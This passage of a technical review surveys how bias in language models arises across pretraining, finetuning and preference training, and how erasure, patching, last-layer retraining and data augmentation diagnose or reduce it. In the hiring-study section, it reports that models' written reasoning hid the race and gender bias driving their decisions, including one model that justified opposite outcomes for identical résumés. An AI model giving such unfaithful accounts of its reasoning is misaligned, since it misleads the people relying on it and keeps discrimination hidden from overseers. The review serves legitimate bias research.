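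In *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, McGovern (2021) used the same estimates to give biased documents less weight instead of deleting them. On a small Wikipedia corpus, this lowered the science-and-arts score from 0.577 to 0.461. The weights apply to only one association, so a developer would have to repeat the procedure for each additional one.

### Swapping instruction data

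Researchers can also keep a pretrained model fixed and vary its finetuning. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, on both their own associated instruction dataset and the other model's, using three random seeds for each combination. A bias that comes from instruction data should be similar in models finetuned on the same dataset, while a bias that comes from pretraining should be similar in models built from the same pretrained model.

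The study measured 32 cognitive biases, such as judging an argument's validity partly by how believable its conclusion is. Only a few, such as stereotyping and favouring one's own group, concern social groups, so the results apply to societal bias mainly by analogy.

The researchers then grouped the models in different ways and measured how distinct the groups were. The silhouette score below runs from −1 to 1, and a higher score means tighter, better separated groups.

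| Models grouped by | One score per bias | One score per test scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |

Pretraining explained the pattern better on both measures, but even the best score was close to zero, so the groups overlapped considerably. Instruction data also had a small but statistically significant effect on the scenario scores. The result was clearer on one test of belief bias, where the original instruction-tuned models had scored −0.32 (OLMo) and 0.50 (T5). After the swap, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive.

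Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which takes less compute than full tuning because it trains only a small set of added weights. They also cut one dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. Fuller instruction tuning might have had a larger effect, but they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully tuned.

OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pretraining text. If the text explains the pattern, the biases may be an outer failure or accurate learning, but if the architecture explains it, inductive bias is responsible. The swap therefore indicates the stage of training where the biases arose, but not what kind of failure occurred there.

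### Varying preference training

Barnhart and colleagues varied the preference training. To score each adjective, they compared its probability after tweets in African American English with its probability after tweets in Standard American English, then averaged the logarithm of the ratio. If a model treated the dialects alike, every adjective would score zero.

One study trained Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), RLOO (a reinforcement learning method) and ORPO. The model's covert associations with dialect survived all three, though ORPO changed them more than at least one of the other methods did. ORPO uses no reference model, so a penalty for moving away from one cannot explain why the associations survived it. However, the training was fairly short and used LoRA, and either could have kept the model close to where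 it started.

Instruction tuning before DPO made the associations harder to change. When the researchers named racial groups openly, DPO on the base model shifted the average score by 0.365 towards white people. After instruction tuning, DPO shifted it by only 0.032. The covert shift, towards African American English, fell from 0.175 to 0.053. A developer who tested DPO only on an instruction-tuned model might conclude that preference training has little influence on bias.

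Another experiment tested whether the models had simply seen too little African American English. Barnhart and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo to translate about 75,000 preference examples into the dialect, then trained the models on the translations. Scores shifted towards African American English, but the overall pattern remained. Because the preferred and rejected answers were both in the dialect, the experiment tested exposure to it, not rewards for treating its speakers fairly.

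None of these datasets targeted covert bias, so the experiments leave open whether preference training can remove it. Llama 3 Instruct, which Meta had post-trained much more extensively, came closest to treating favourable and unfavourable adjectives alike. But it linked nearly all of them more strongly with Standard American English, which Barnhart and colleagues regard as a new bias.

### When bias appears during training

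The most extensive study of training stages is *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested over 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The models included three sizes of OLMo 2, from 1 to 13 billion parameters, and several versions of Pythia, another open model.

They used StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, a similar set of sentence pairs. In one example, the stereotyped sentence calls people in Italy "lazy" and the contradicting one calls them "diligent". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher length-adjusted probability. They also tried a multiple-choice test, but the early checkpoints tended to pick the same answer letter whatever the question.

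The table shows the CrowS-Pairs scores of the smallest OLMo 2 model. Mid-training is the shorter run on selected data that follows pretraining.

| Point in training | All pairs | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1% | 56.9% | 52.6% | 20.7% |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9% | 59.7% | 55.5% | 34.2% |
| 6.8% of pretraining | 58.1% | 63.4% | 58.5% | 43.2% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% | 64.7% | 59.5% | 43.2% |
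| End of mid-training | 59.8% | 62.2% | 60.0% | 43.2% |
| Finished assistant | 59.7% | 65.6% | 56.3% | 44.1% |

Yahia and colleagues report that bias was acquired in the first 6.8% of pretraining, with nearly two thirds of the overall rise in the first 0.5%. Total bias hardly changed after pretraining, although it rose in some categories and fell in others.

The untrained network in the first row has learned no stereotypes, yet it preferred the stereotyped sentence in 57% of the gender pairs and only 21% of the religion pairs. The wording of the pairs alone can therefore push a score well away from 50%. The trained model's 43% for religion is more than 20 points higher than where the model began, although on its own it looks like a slight preference against stereotypes.

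The researchers suggest that models learn stereotypes as part of learning which words occur together. To test this, they counted how often the relevant words appeared within 40 words of each other in samples of the models' own training text. For two words u and v, they calculated

PMI(u, v) = log₂[P(u, v) / (P(u) P(v))],

which is zero if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they do so twice as often. They then subtracted the value for the contradicting word ("Italy" and "diligent") from the value for the stereotyped one ("Italy" and "lazy").

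The larger this difference, the more a model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence, even after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent at the start of training, significant from step 2,000 onwards, and fairly stable after the early rise. One would expect this pattern if the model had learned accurately from its text. But it is only a correlation, because nobody edited the text to test whether the model's preferences would change as a result.

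Across 40 pretraining checkpoints, the bias score also correlated at 0.90 with the score on a word-prediction test. That is weaker evidence, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate.

### Random seeds and data recipes

Yahia and colleagues measured the effect of chance by comparing ten Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. The final CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8% and the StereoSet scores from 56.6% to 59.5%. Scores for individual categories varied much more. Those for physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the range represents a difference of just 14 pairs.

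They then compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that another team had trained on different mixtures of text, keeping the architecture and the amount of training the same. The table shows some of the comparisons, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | 56.2% (53.8–58.5) | 61.0% (58.9–63.1) |
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.3% (53.9–58.7) | 60.4% (58.3–62.5) |
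| Falcon and Common Crawl | 56.1% (53.7–58.4) | 61.7% (59.6–63.8) |
| The same, top 10% by a quality filter | 59.8% (57.4–62.1) | 63.7% (61.6–65.7) |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.2% (56.8–61.5) | 61.9% (59.9–64.0) |
| The same, top 3% by an educational filter | 52.0% (49.6–54.4) | 60.0% (57.9–62.1) |

Removing Reddit made almost no difference to the total score on either test. It brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but moved the race scores in opposite directions. One quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points on Falcon and Common Crawl, but lowered it by 1.9 points on DCLM-Baseline. As the share of DCLM-Baseline in a mixture with Dolma 1.7 increased, the CrowS-Pairs score rose steadily, but the StereoSet score went up and down.

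The educational filter is the exception. It lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 7 points, and the intervals before and after do not overlap. But the StereoSet score fell by only 2 points, with overlapping intervals, so the filter may have changed something specific to the CrowS-Pairs sentences.

Two models can differ in bias even if their intervals overlap. All the models were evaluated on the same tests, so comparing their results pair by pair would detect smaller differences. But the intervals cover only the uncertainty from the limited number of test pairs, not the variation between seeds, because the comparison used one model per recipe.

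The standard deviation across the 25 recipes was 1.77 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.14 on StereoSet, compared with 1.21 and 0.84 across the ten Pythia seeds. If chance affected both groups of models equally, it would account for about half the variance between recipes (1.21²/1.77² = 0.47 on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84²/1.14² = 0.54 on StereoSet). The Pythia models were smaller and had a different training corpus, so these shares are rough estimates.

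### Activation patching before and after post-training

Yahia and colleagues also looked inside three small models, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, using activation patching. This involves copying a model's internal state from one run into another. They processed each sentence three times:

1. In the clean run, they recorded the model's state at every word and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the word naming the group, such as "Italy".
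3. In the patched run, they kept the noise but restored one state from the clean run.

They measured the model's preference as the average log-probability of the stereotyped sentence minus that of the contradicting one. The effect of restoring a state is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

so 1 means that the state fully restores the preference and 0 means that it has no effect.

In OLMo 2, restoring the group word's state at the first layer recovered 70% of the lost gender preference before post-training and 69% after it. Yahia and colleagues then copied states between the pretrained model and the assistant, in both directions. The copied states worked almost as well as the recipient's own, with differences of at most 0.024 at the first layer in all three model families. They conclude that post-training largely preserves the representations of bias that a model acquired in pretraining.

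Across three model families and three types of stereotype, changes in the strength of the preferences ranged from −8.9% to +14.1%. Only three of the nine changes were statistically distinguishable from zero, and all three were increases.

This is good evidence that the two versions process these sentences similarly, but the similarity may not be specific to bias. Post-training changed the weights very little. On a scale where 1 means identical direction, the typical similarity between corresponding weight matrices was 0.987 or higher in all three families. States copied between such similar networks might work equally well for abilities that post-training does change. A comparison with one of those abilities would show whether stereotypes are unusually resistant to post-training.

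The method also accounts for only part of the measured preference. In the pretrained OLMo 2 model, adding noise to the group word reduced the gender preference from 0.241 to 0.145, so 60% remained. The noise may have left some information about the group intact, or the stereotyped word may be more common in English whoever the sentence is about.

### Whether debiasing belongs in pretraining

Yahia and colleagues' timeline shows that these preferences form early and survive ordinary post-training. They conclude that effective debiasing requires interventions during pretraining, but this does not follow, because they tested no post-training method designed to change the probability a model assigns to stereotyped sentences. Differences in pretraining data among the 25 models they compared also had little effect on the overall scores, with the partial exception of the educational filter.

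Sentence probabilities may also miss changes in how an assistant behaves. Thaler and colleagues found that an earlier OLMo model mentioned women much more often after post-training. A user who asks for a story about an engineer would notice that change, even if the model still ranked sentence pairs the same way.

The 25 data recipes are not a fair test of debiasing in pretraining either, because none was designed to reduce bias. Targeted attempts are rare because pretraining takes so much compute. Even BERT, a fairly simple language model from 2018, takes more than 500 GPU-hours (hours on a single graphics processor) to pretrain.

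Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, reduced this to about 30 GPU-hours by using a small model trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child has encountered by age 13. They first applied existing debiasing methods to this model and to BERT, and the two responded similarly (correlation 0.98). That figure probably overstates the match, because it is based on only about eight variants and was calculated for whichever combination of bias and performance gave the highest correlation.

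One experiment changed the pretraining text by following every sentence that contained a gendered term with a copy that swapped the gender, which made the corpus 59% larger. This clearly reduced bias, measured as the average of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores. In a control run that duplicated the same number of random sentences, bias fell only slightly, so most of the improvement came from the gender balance rather than the repetition. Four runs of the gender-swap experiment with different seeds gave similar results.

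In another experiment, deleting the 3.4% of sentences that classifiers had marked as toxic or hateful reduced bias significantly, and by more than deleting the same number of other sentences. But when Llama 3.3 70B instead rewrote the marked sentences in inoffensive language, bias fell surprisingly little.

Rewriting worked less well than deletion, so offensive wording was probably not the whole problem. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting model may have introduced biases of its own. The model was also told to preserve the meaning, so an insulting claim about a group may have survived in politer words.

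These experiments support the case for pretraining interventions better than the 25 recipes do, because they changed the text deliberately and included controls. However, the models were small and predicted hidden words in a sentence instead of writing text. Trhlik and colleagues recommend using such small models to explore ideas that researchers would then check on larger ones.

### Why a remedy need not reveal an origin

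Even a well-controlled experiment shows only what removes a bias, which may differ from what produced it. Suppose a corpus uses "he" for 70% of engineers, and the learning method exaggerates this to 90%. A developer adds a gender-swapped copy of every sentence. The corpus is now balanced, so the method has no imbalance to exaggerate, and the model gives "he" a probability of 50%. Changing the data removed all 40 points of bias, although the learning method contributed 20 of them.

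A later stage of training can also cancel a bias that began in an earlier one. In the original engineer example, rewarding "she" sufficiently more than "he" would bring the assistant to an even split, but this would not show that the stereotype came from the reward.

The reverse mistake is to conclude that a source did not contribute to a bias because removing it changes nothing. Reddit may well have taught the models some stereotypes, but if news sites and blogs contain the same associations, a model trained without Reddit will learn them anyway. Removing any one of these sources would then have little effect, even though together they account for the bias.

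Ngo's measure shows what would have prevented a failure, which is often what a developer needs to know. But he introduces it as a way to make precise what caused the failure, and it doesn't measure that. In the gender-swap example, it correctly shows that better data would solve the problem, but it would also classify the failure as outer, which would hide the role of inductive bias.

To locate the source of a bias, researchers can add suspect text to the training data as well as remove it. They could train one model on a balanced corpus and another on the same corpus plus the suspect text, with enough repeated runs to rule out chance. If only the second model is biased, the text is sufficient to produce the bias. They could also remove the text from the full corpus and train on the rest, and if that model is still biased, the text is not necessary. At 30 GPU-hours a run, both tests would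 be feasible.

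## Editing a trained model to locate a bias

Retraining a large language model costs too much for most researchers, and outsiders rarely have the training data. Editing a trained model is far cheaper. A researcher changes only some of its internal numbers and measures whether the bias changes.

An edit of this kind shows which parts of a network a biased output depends on, but not how training produced them. The 90% model from the engineer example must store the link between engineers and "he" somewhere, whether its bias is an outer failure or accurate learning. But edits can help establish whether information about a group drives a decision, and whether the network had already learned what it needed to behave well. Both findings help distinguish goal misgeneralisation from other failures.

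### Removing a direction

Inside a network, each word is a vector, and a concept such as gender often corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these vectors. To remove the concept, researchers take a unit vector v along that direction and replace every vector x with

x′ = x − (x·v)v.

The product x·v measures how far x extends along v, so x′ has no component left in that direction.

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) points from male to female, "nurse" is (2, 1) and "engineer" is (−2, −1). For "nurse", x·v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the new vector is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). "Engineer" becomes (−0.8, 0.6). Both words now score zero for gender, but they still lie on opposite sides of the origin, so a program can separate them along the remaining direction as easily as before.

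This happens with real word vectors too. The 2016 debiasing method that kept "queen" female while neutralising "receptionist" derives a gender direction from ten pairs of words and uses projection to remove it from every word that is not gendered by definition. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested the resulting vectors and those from a later method, which concentrates gender in one coordinate during training and then drops that coordinate. They took the words that had leaned most strongly male or female in the original vectors and checked whether they could still recover the lean. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in both tests.

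| Test | Projection: before | Projection: after | Dropped coordinate: before | Dropped coordinate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting 1,000 words into two clusters | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Predicting the lean of 4,000 words new to the classifier | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Both methods substantially reduced bias by their designers' measure, projection on the gender direction. But most pairs of words stayed about as similar as before. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

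Some of this grouping reflects subject matter rather than stereotypes, because the words that leaned most included "breastfeeding" on one side and "training camp" on the other. For the more relevant case of professions, Gonen and Goldberg counted the male-leaning words among each profession's nearest neighbours. The correlation between this count and the profession's original lean was 0.747 before projection and 0.606 after. A hiring model trained on the edited vectors could therefore still use these associations to learn to prefer men.

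A small example in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) shows why deleting information about a group may not be enough to remove a bias. A model predicts an outcome from a person's group r, which is 0 or 1, and a measurement u, which tends to be higher in group 1. Ordinary training gives a score of about 0.7u + 0.7r. Without r, the model would still favour group 1 through u. Training the model against a second one, which learned to predict the group from the first model's output, changed the score to 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The negative weight on r cancels the part of u that comes from group membership. The model needed r to treat the groups alike, so an edit that erased r would have made this correction impossible.

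### Better erasure and what it leaves behind

*LEACE* (2023) introduces a more thorough method, least-squares concept erasure. It rests on a theorem about linear classifiers, which predict a label from a weighted sum of a vector's numbers. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average vector is the same for every label. The method makes the averages equal with the edit

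x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all edits that combine a linear map with a shift and achieve this, LEACE changes the vectors least on average.

The researchers used it to remove gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, from which a classifier predicted each person's profession. They measured bias as the gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession, combined across professions. The edit reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the profession classifier to the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement, even though a linear classifier could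 no longer predict gender from those representations.

Equal averages overall can hide differences within each profession. In this invented example, each cell shows the value of one coordinate after erasure.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 1 (80 people) | 4 (20 people) |
| Surgeons | −4 (20 people) | −1 (80 people) |
| Average | 0 | 0 |

The averages for women and men are equal, so the erasure has met its criterion. But anyone who knows a person's profession can tell their gender from the coordinate.

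*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem is unavoidable whenever the erased attribute is associated with the task. Suppose an edit gave female and male nurses the same average, n, and female and male surgeons the same average, s. The overall averages would then be 0.8n + 0.2s for women and 0.2n + 0.8s for men. These are equal only if n = s, so making them equal would also remove the difference between nurses and surgeons. In the paper's tests of LEACE on four image models, with 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, the erased attribute remained detectable among images with the same task label in all four models. The paper is about privacy, but its proof also applies to gender and occupation. If some bias remains after a researcher erases gender from a model of occupations, the researcher therefore cannot conclude that the remaining bias is unrelated to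 gender.

### Swapping one component at a time

Causal mediation analysis can trace a bias to smaller parts of a network. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied it to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019. After the words "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaced "nurse", the probabilities became 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect of the replacement is the proportional change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

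They then divided this effect between the parts of the network:

- The indirect effect of a component is the change when the sentence still contains "nurse" but the component takes the value it had for "man". If this alone doubles the ratio to 0.28, the indirect effect is 1.
- The direct effect is the change when the sentence contains "man" but the component keeps its value for "nurse". It measures the influence that travels by other routes.

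Yahia and colleagues' patching experiments follow a similar logic.

Vig and colleagues also studied attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the network draws on. They used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer), and replaced "she" with "he". The smallest standard GPT-2 has 144 heads, but changing 10 of them had as much effect as changing them all. Most of the influential heads were in the middle layers, whereas the most influential neurons were in the word representations and the first layer.

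An untrained copy of the network showed much smaller effects, so the large effects came from training. But the experiment doesn't show whether the network copied the association in the text accurately or exaggerated it, since either could leave the association in a few heads. Replacing "nurse" with "man" also changes the sentence's literal meaning. A component with a large effect may encode the ordinary knowledge that a man is usually "he", which the designers would want to keep. Replacing "nurse" with a profession that has no gender stereotype would test the stereotype more directly.

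### Retraining only the last layer

A hair-colour network that misclassifies blond men may never have learned what blond hair looks like on a man, or it may have learned this but given it too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found a simple way to tell which. A classifier's earlier layers compute features of the input, and its last layer makes a decision from their weighted sum. They froze the earlier layers and replaced the last one with a new layer trained on a small dataset in which every group was the same size.

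| Task | Misleading cue | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising blond hair | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| Telling waterbirds from landbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Judging how two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Mentions of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

For hair colour, the repair nearly matched the 88.9% reached by Sagawa and colleagues' method, which trains the whole network, though average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%. The frozen layers must therefore have contained the features needed to recognise blond hair on men, and the original last layer underused them. This favours goal misgeneralisation over missing knowledge, because Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if a little tuning is enough to make the model do the intended task.

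An experiment with images of birds supports the same reading. The researchers trained a network on images in which the background always matched the type of bird. The network classified only 38.4% of the group it did worst on correctly, but scored 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. It had learned to recognise the birds even though the background alone would have been enough to classify the training images.

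The features need not have come from the biased training data, because the networks for hair colour and birds started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs. The researchers found similar results on simpler images without this pretraining, except when the misleading cue was perfectly reliable in training and the real feature was much harder to learn. In that case, a new last layer could not recover the real feature well.

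Like changes to training data, a successful repair doesn't necessarily show where the fault began. Retraining the last layer on fair ratings might also repair a hiring model that had learned from prejudiced ratings, so researchers still have to inspect the labels. This matters for the toxic-comment task, where the labels are people's opinions of comments that mention groups such as Muslims or Black people. The gain there was smaller, and Sagawa and colleagues' method did no better, at 69.9%. Missing features could explain this, as could inconsistent or prejudiced labels.

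Some of the shortcut may remain even when accuracy recovers. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, used photographs of skin lesions in which nearly half of the benign cases, but none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch on the skin. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%, but lowered it on benign lesions without one from 94% to 78%. The new layer still relied on some neurons that responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise. Retraining the last layer can only change how much weight each whole neuron gets, so it cannot separate the two responses.

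### Race and gender in hiring decisions

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) edited the internals of language models that screened job applicants. They tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model read real résumés for IT jobs and decided whether to interview the candidate. The researchers changed only the name and pronouns, to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and compared the interview rates.

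Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. One was a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another explicitly ruled out discrimination for or against disadvantaged groups. In a simple version of the task, these instructions seemed to work, and the gaps were close to zero.

The bias came back when the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap grew from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. These gaps disappeared when the models wrote brief reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across the main comparisons, the gaps reached 12 points.

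Whenever the added context produced a bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the bias, but removing that language made little difference. The bias also appeared with descriptions of General Motors and Palantir.

None of this was visible in the models' written reasoning. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no case in which a model cited race or gender. The researchers also looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the name changed. One described a career in military IT. The model called these skills transferable and recommended an interview for a Black woman, but it counted the same background against a white man and rejected him. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (2025) reports a similar mismatch in five models, with a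 correlation below 0.6 between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answer.

To edit the four open models, Karvonen and Marks ran them on a separate set of invented decisions and recorded their activations, the values that a network computes as it processes text. They took the difference between the average activations for two groups, such as Black and white people, and scaled it to a unit vector u. They did not set each activation's component along u to zero, as simple projection does, but moved it to the midpoint b between the two groups' averages:

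x′ = x − (x·u − b)u.

If the groups average 3 and 7 along u, the edit sets every activation's component along u to the midpoint, 5. The researchers didn't use zero because it might be far from anything the network normally produces, and in early trials setting the component to zero severely damaged the Gemma 3 models. They applied the edit for race and gender together, at every word and in every layer.

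The edit usually reduced the gaps to under 1 point, and always to under 2.5. It also worked when the résumés contained no names and the only hint of race was membership of a university's alumni network, such as Georgetown's or that of Howard, a historically Black university. The researchers had derived the direction from other signs of race, so this result is good evidence that the models inferred race from the university and used it in their decisions.

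The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. It had a larger side effect in the realistic hiring task, where the smaller Gemma 3 model's overall interview rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But raising one group's rate by 12 points to match the other's would raise the average by only 6 points, so the edit probably also made the model less strict in general.

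### What caused the hiring bias

These models meet one condition for goal misgeneralisation, since they could decide fairly in the simple task. But we don't know whether labellers rewarded even-handed answers or ones that favoured particular groups, and the same is true of the assistants that invented mostly female characters. The internal edit would work equally well in both cases, because it stops the models from using race and gender regardless of how they learned to do so.

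Comparisons between models suggest that the direction of a model's bias depends on how its developers trained it. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models and found that OpenAI's models favoured white candidates by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black candidates by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no gap in 2026. Both post-training and the pretraining data changed over those years, so the comparison does not identify which stage was responsible.

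The models also don't seem to follow one simple rule, such as "favour women". In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated women as better qualified than men with identical résumés and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended paying them less. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that inclusive wording in a job advertisement led models to favour non-white candidates, while wording about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage. These preferences reverse with the question or the wording, so they are hard to describe as a single unintended goal.

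### Unused information and backup pathways

A network can represent a person's race without using it. Vig and colleagues warn that a classifier trained to read an attribute from a network's activations may find information that plays no part in the output. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes models that approved Black and white applicants at similar rates but still carried a signal associated with race. The researchers could reverse decisions in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 by amplifying that signal. This shows that the signal can affect a decision when amplified, but not that it does so in normal use. In Llama 3.1, amplifying the signal made the output incoherent before it reliably changed any decisions, so this result is not good evidence that the model doesn't use race.

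Components can be redundant, as overlapping sources of training text can. Suppose two heads each link engineers with "he", and later layers need only one of them. Removing either head leaves the probability of "he" at 90%, but removing both lowers it to 50%. A researcher who tested one head at a time would wrongly conclude that neither contributes to the bias. Vig and colleagues checked for such interactions by comparing the sum of the heads' separate effects with the effect of changing all of them together. The two differed by at most 11.3%, so redundancy probably had little effect in that case.

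Edits to several layers need similar care, because changing one layer alters what the next ones receive. *LEACE* therefore recommends erasing a concept from the first layer, running the edited network to get new activations for the second, and repeating this through the last layer. Damage to other abilities can also be mistaken for evidence that the model relied on the erased concept. Erasing information about parts of speech from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, which would have exaggerated how much the model relied on parts of speech.

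Finally, an edit may suppress a biased output while the association behind it remains. Karvonen and Marks aimed only to keep race and gender from influencing decisions, and they expect that an edited model might still link nurses with caregiving. Researchers could test for this by training the edited network a little further on text unrelated to the groups. If the bias returned, the network must have kept the association, since the new text could not have taught it.

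## Repairing bias under each classification

Developers have to fix what went wrong in training if they want a repair that lasts longer than an edit to the finished model. What went wrong depends on whether the bias is an outer or an inner alignment failure.

| Classification | Repair | Main limit of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly specified objective | Change the labels, rewards or written guidelines | It may not cover situations that nobody specified |
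| Accurate learning | Filter, rewrite, rebalance or tag the text | The text may lose true information |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Add examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer | It fails if the new labels are biased too |
| Contested target | Agree on who decides, then publish the target | Some people will still object |

### Changing rewards and instructions

If the label is wrong, replacing it with a better one can remove most of the bias, as it did for the health-care algorithm that predicted cost. An AI assistant has no single label to replace, so its developers change the reward, and the change they need depends on the model they start with.

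Suppose the starting model writes "he" about an engineer 88% of the time, "she" 10% and "they" 2%, and the developers want "they" 90% of the time. The odds of "they" must rise from 0.02/0.98 to 0.9/0.1, a factor of 441. Under the penalised-reward formula, the reward for "they" must exceed the reward for each of the other two pronouns by β ln 441, or about 6.1β. If β = 0.1, the reward model reaches that gap when labellers prefer "they" about 65% of the time. If β = 1, labellers would have to prefer it 99.8% of the time.

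Developers can also write instructions, or train a model to follow a procedure. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) adapted five techniques that psychologists use to reduce stereotyping in people. They taught them to three models through examples in the prompt, instruction tuning or guided revision of the model's own answers. Revision, alone or combined with tuning, ranked above eleven other debiasing methods. In the best case, average bias fell to 2% while accuracy on reasoning tests was 90%. Bias also fell by up to 14.8% on dimensions the training had not covered, so the models learned something more general than a list of forbidden stereotypes.

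Prompts alone give less consistent results. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two workers a pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured the gap between how often a model chose the worker in that occupation when the pronoun was male and when it was female, then averaged the sizes of the gaps. The average was 27.8% for Llama 3 8B. Asking the model to review its own answers did not reduce the average, which was then between 28.5% and 29.6%. Replacing the occupations with neutral placeholders, then asking again with the original words, lowered it to 5.7%. But the placeholder method barely changed the pattern of bias in Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B.

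### Counterfactual augmentation

If a model has accurately copied a slanted corpus, developers can change the corpus. The best-known method is counterfactual data augmentation, the gender swapping that Trhlik and colleagues tested in pretraining. For the 100 engineer sentences, it works as follows:

1. Make a list of paired words, such as "he" and "she" or "father" and "mother".
2. Find every sentence that contains a listed word. Here, that is all 100.
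3. Copy each sentence and swap the listed words. The 90 "he" sentences produce 90 new "she" sentences, and the 10 "she" sentences produce 10 new "he" sentences.
4. Train on the originals and copies together. There are now 100 sentences of each kind, so the loss is lowest at q = 0.5.

The even-handed model now has the lowest loss of the three instead of the highest.

Swapping gendered words can introduce errors. "Her" becomes "his" in "her drawings" but "him" in "the firm hired her", so a program has to analyse the grammar. Some swapped sentences are false, such as one in which a man gives birth. The resulting model also still assumes a gender every time, writing "he" in half of cases and "she" in the other half. A developer who wants "they" has to add sentences that use it.

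Swapping gendered words also leaves in place any cue missing from the swap list. Suppose that in a hiring dataset, recruiters hired 30% of the men and 15% of the equally qualified women, and every woman's record mentions a women's college. Swapping names and pronouns gives each record a copy of the other gender with the same hiring decision. The name no longer predicts the decision, but records that mention the college still have a hiring rate of 15%, so a model can still penalise the women who attended it. The developer would have to correct the recruiters' decisions.

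*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that methods of this kind take substantial resources to apply to large models and often need manual annotation, which ties them to particular cultures and categories of bias. The paper's alternative automatically searches for prompts that reveal a bias, then fine-tunes the model to make its predictions on those prompts more alike. Reducing bias for one group can also worsen outcomes for another. *TriCon-Fair* (2025) attributes this problem to methods that treat biased and unbiased examples independently.

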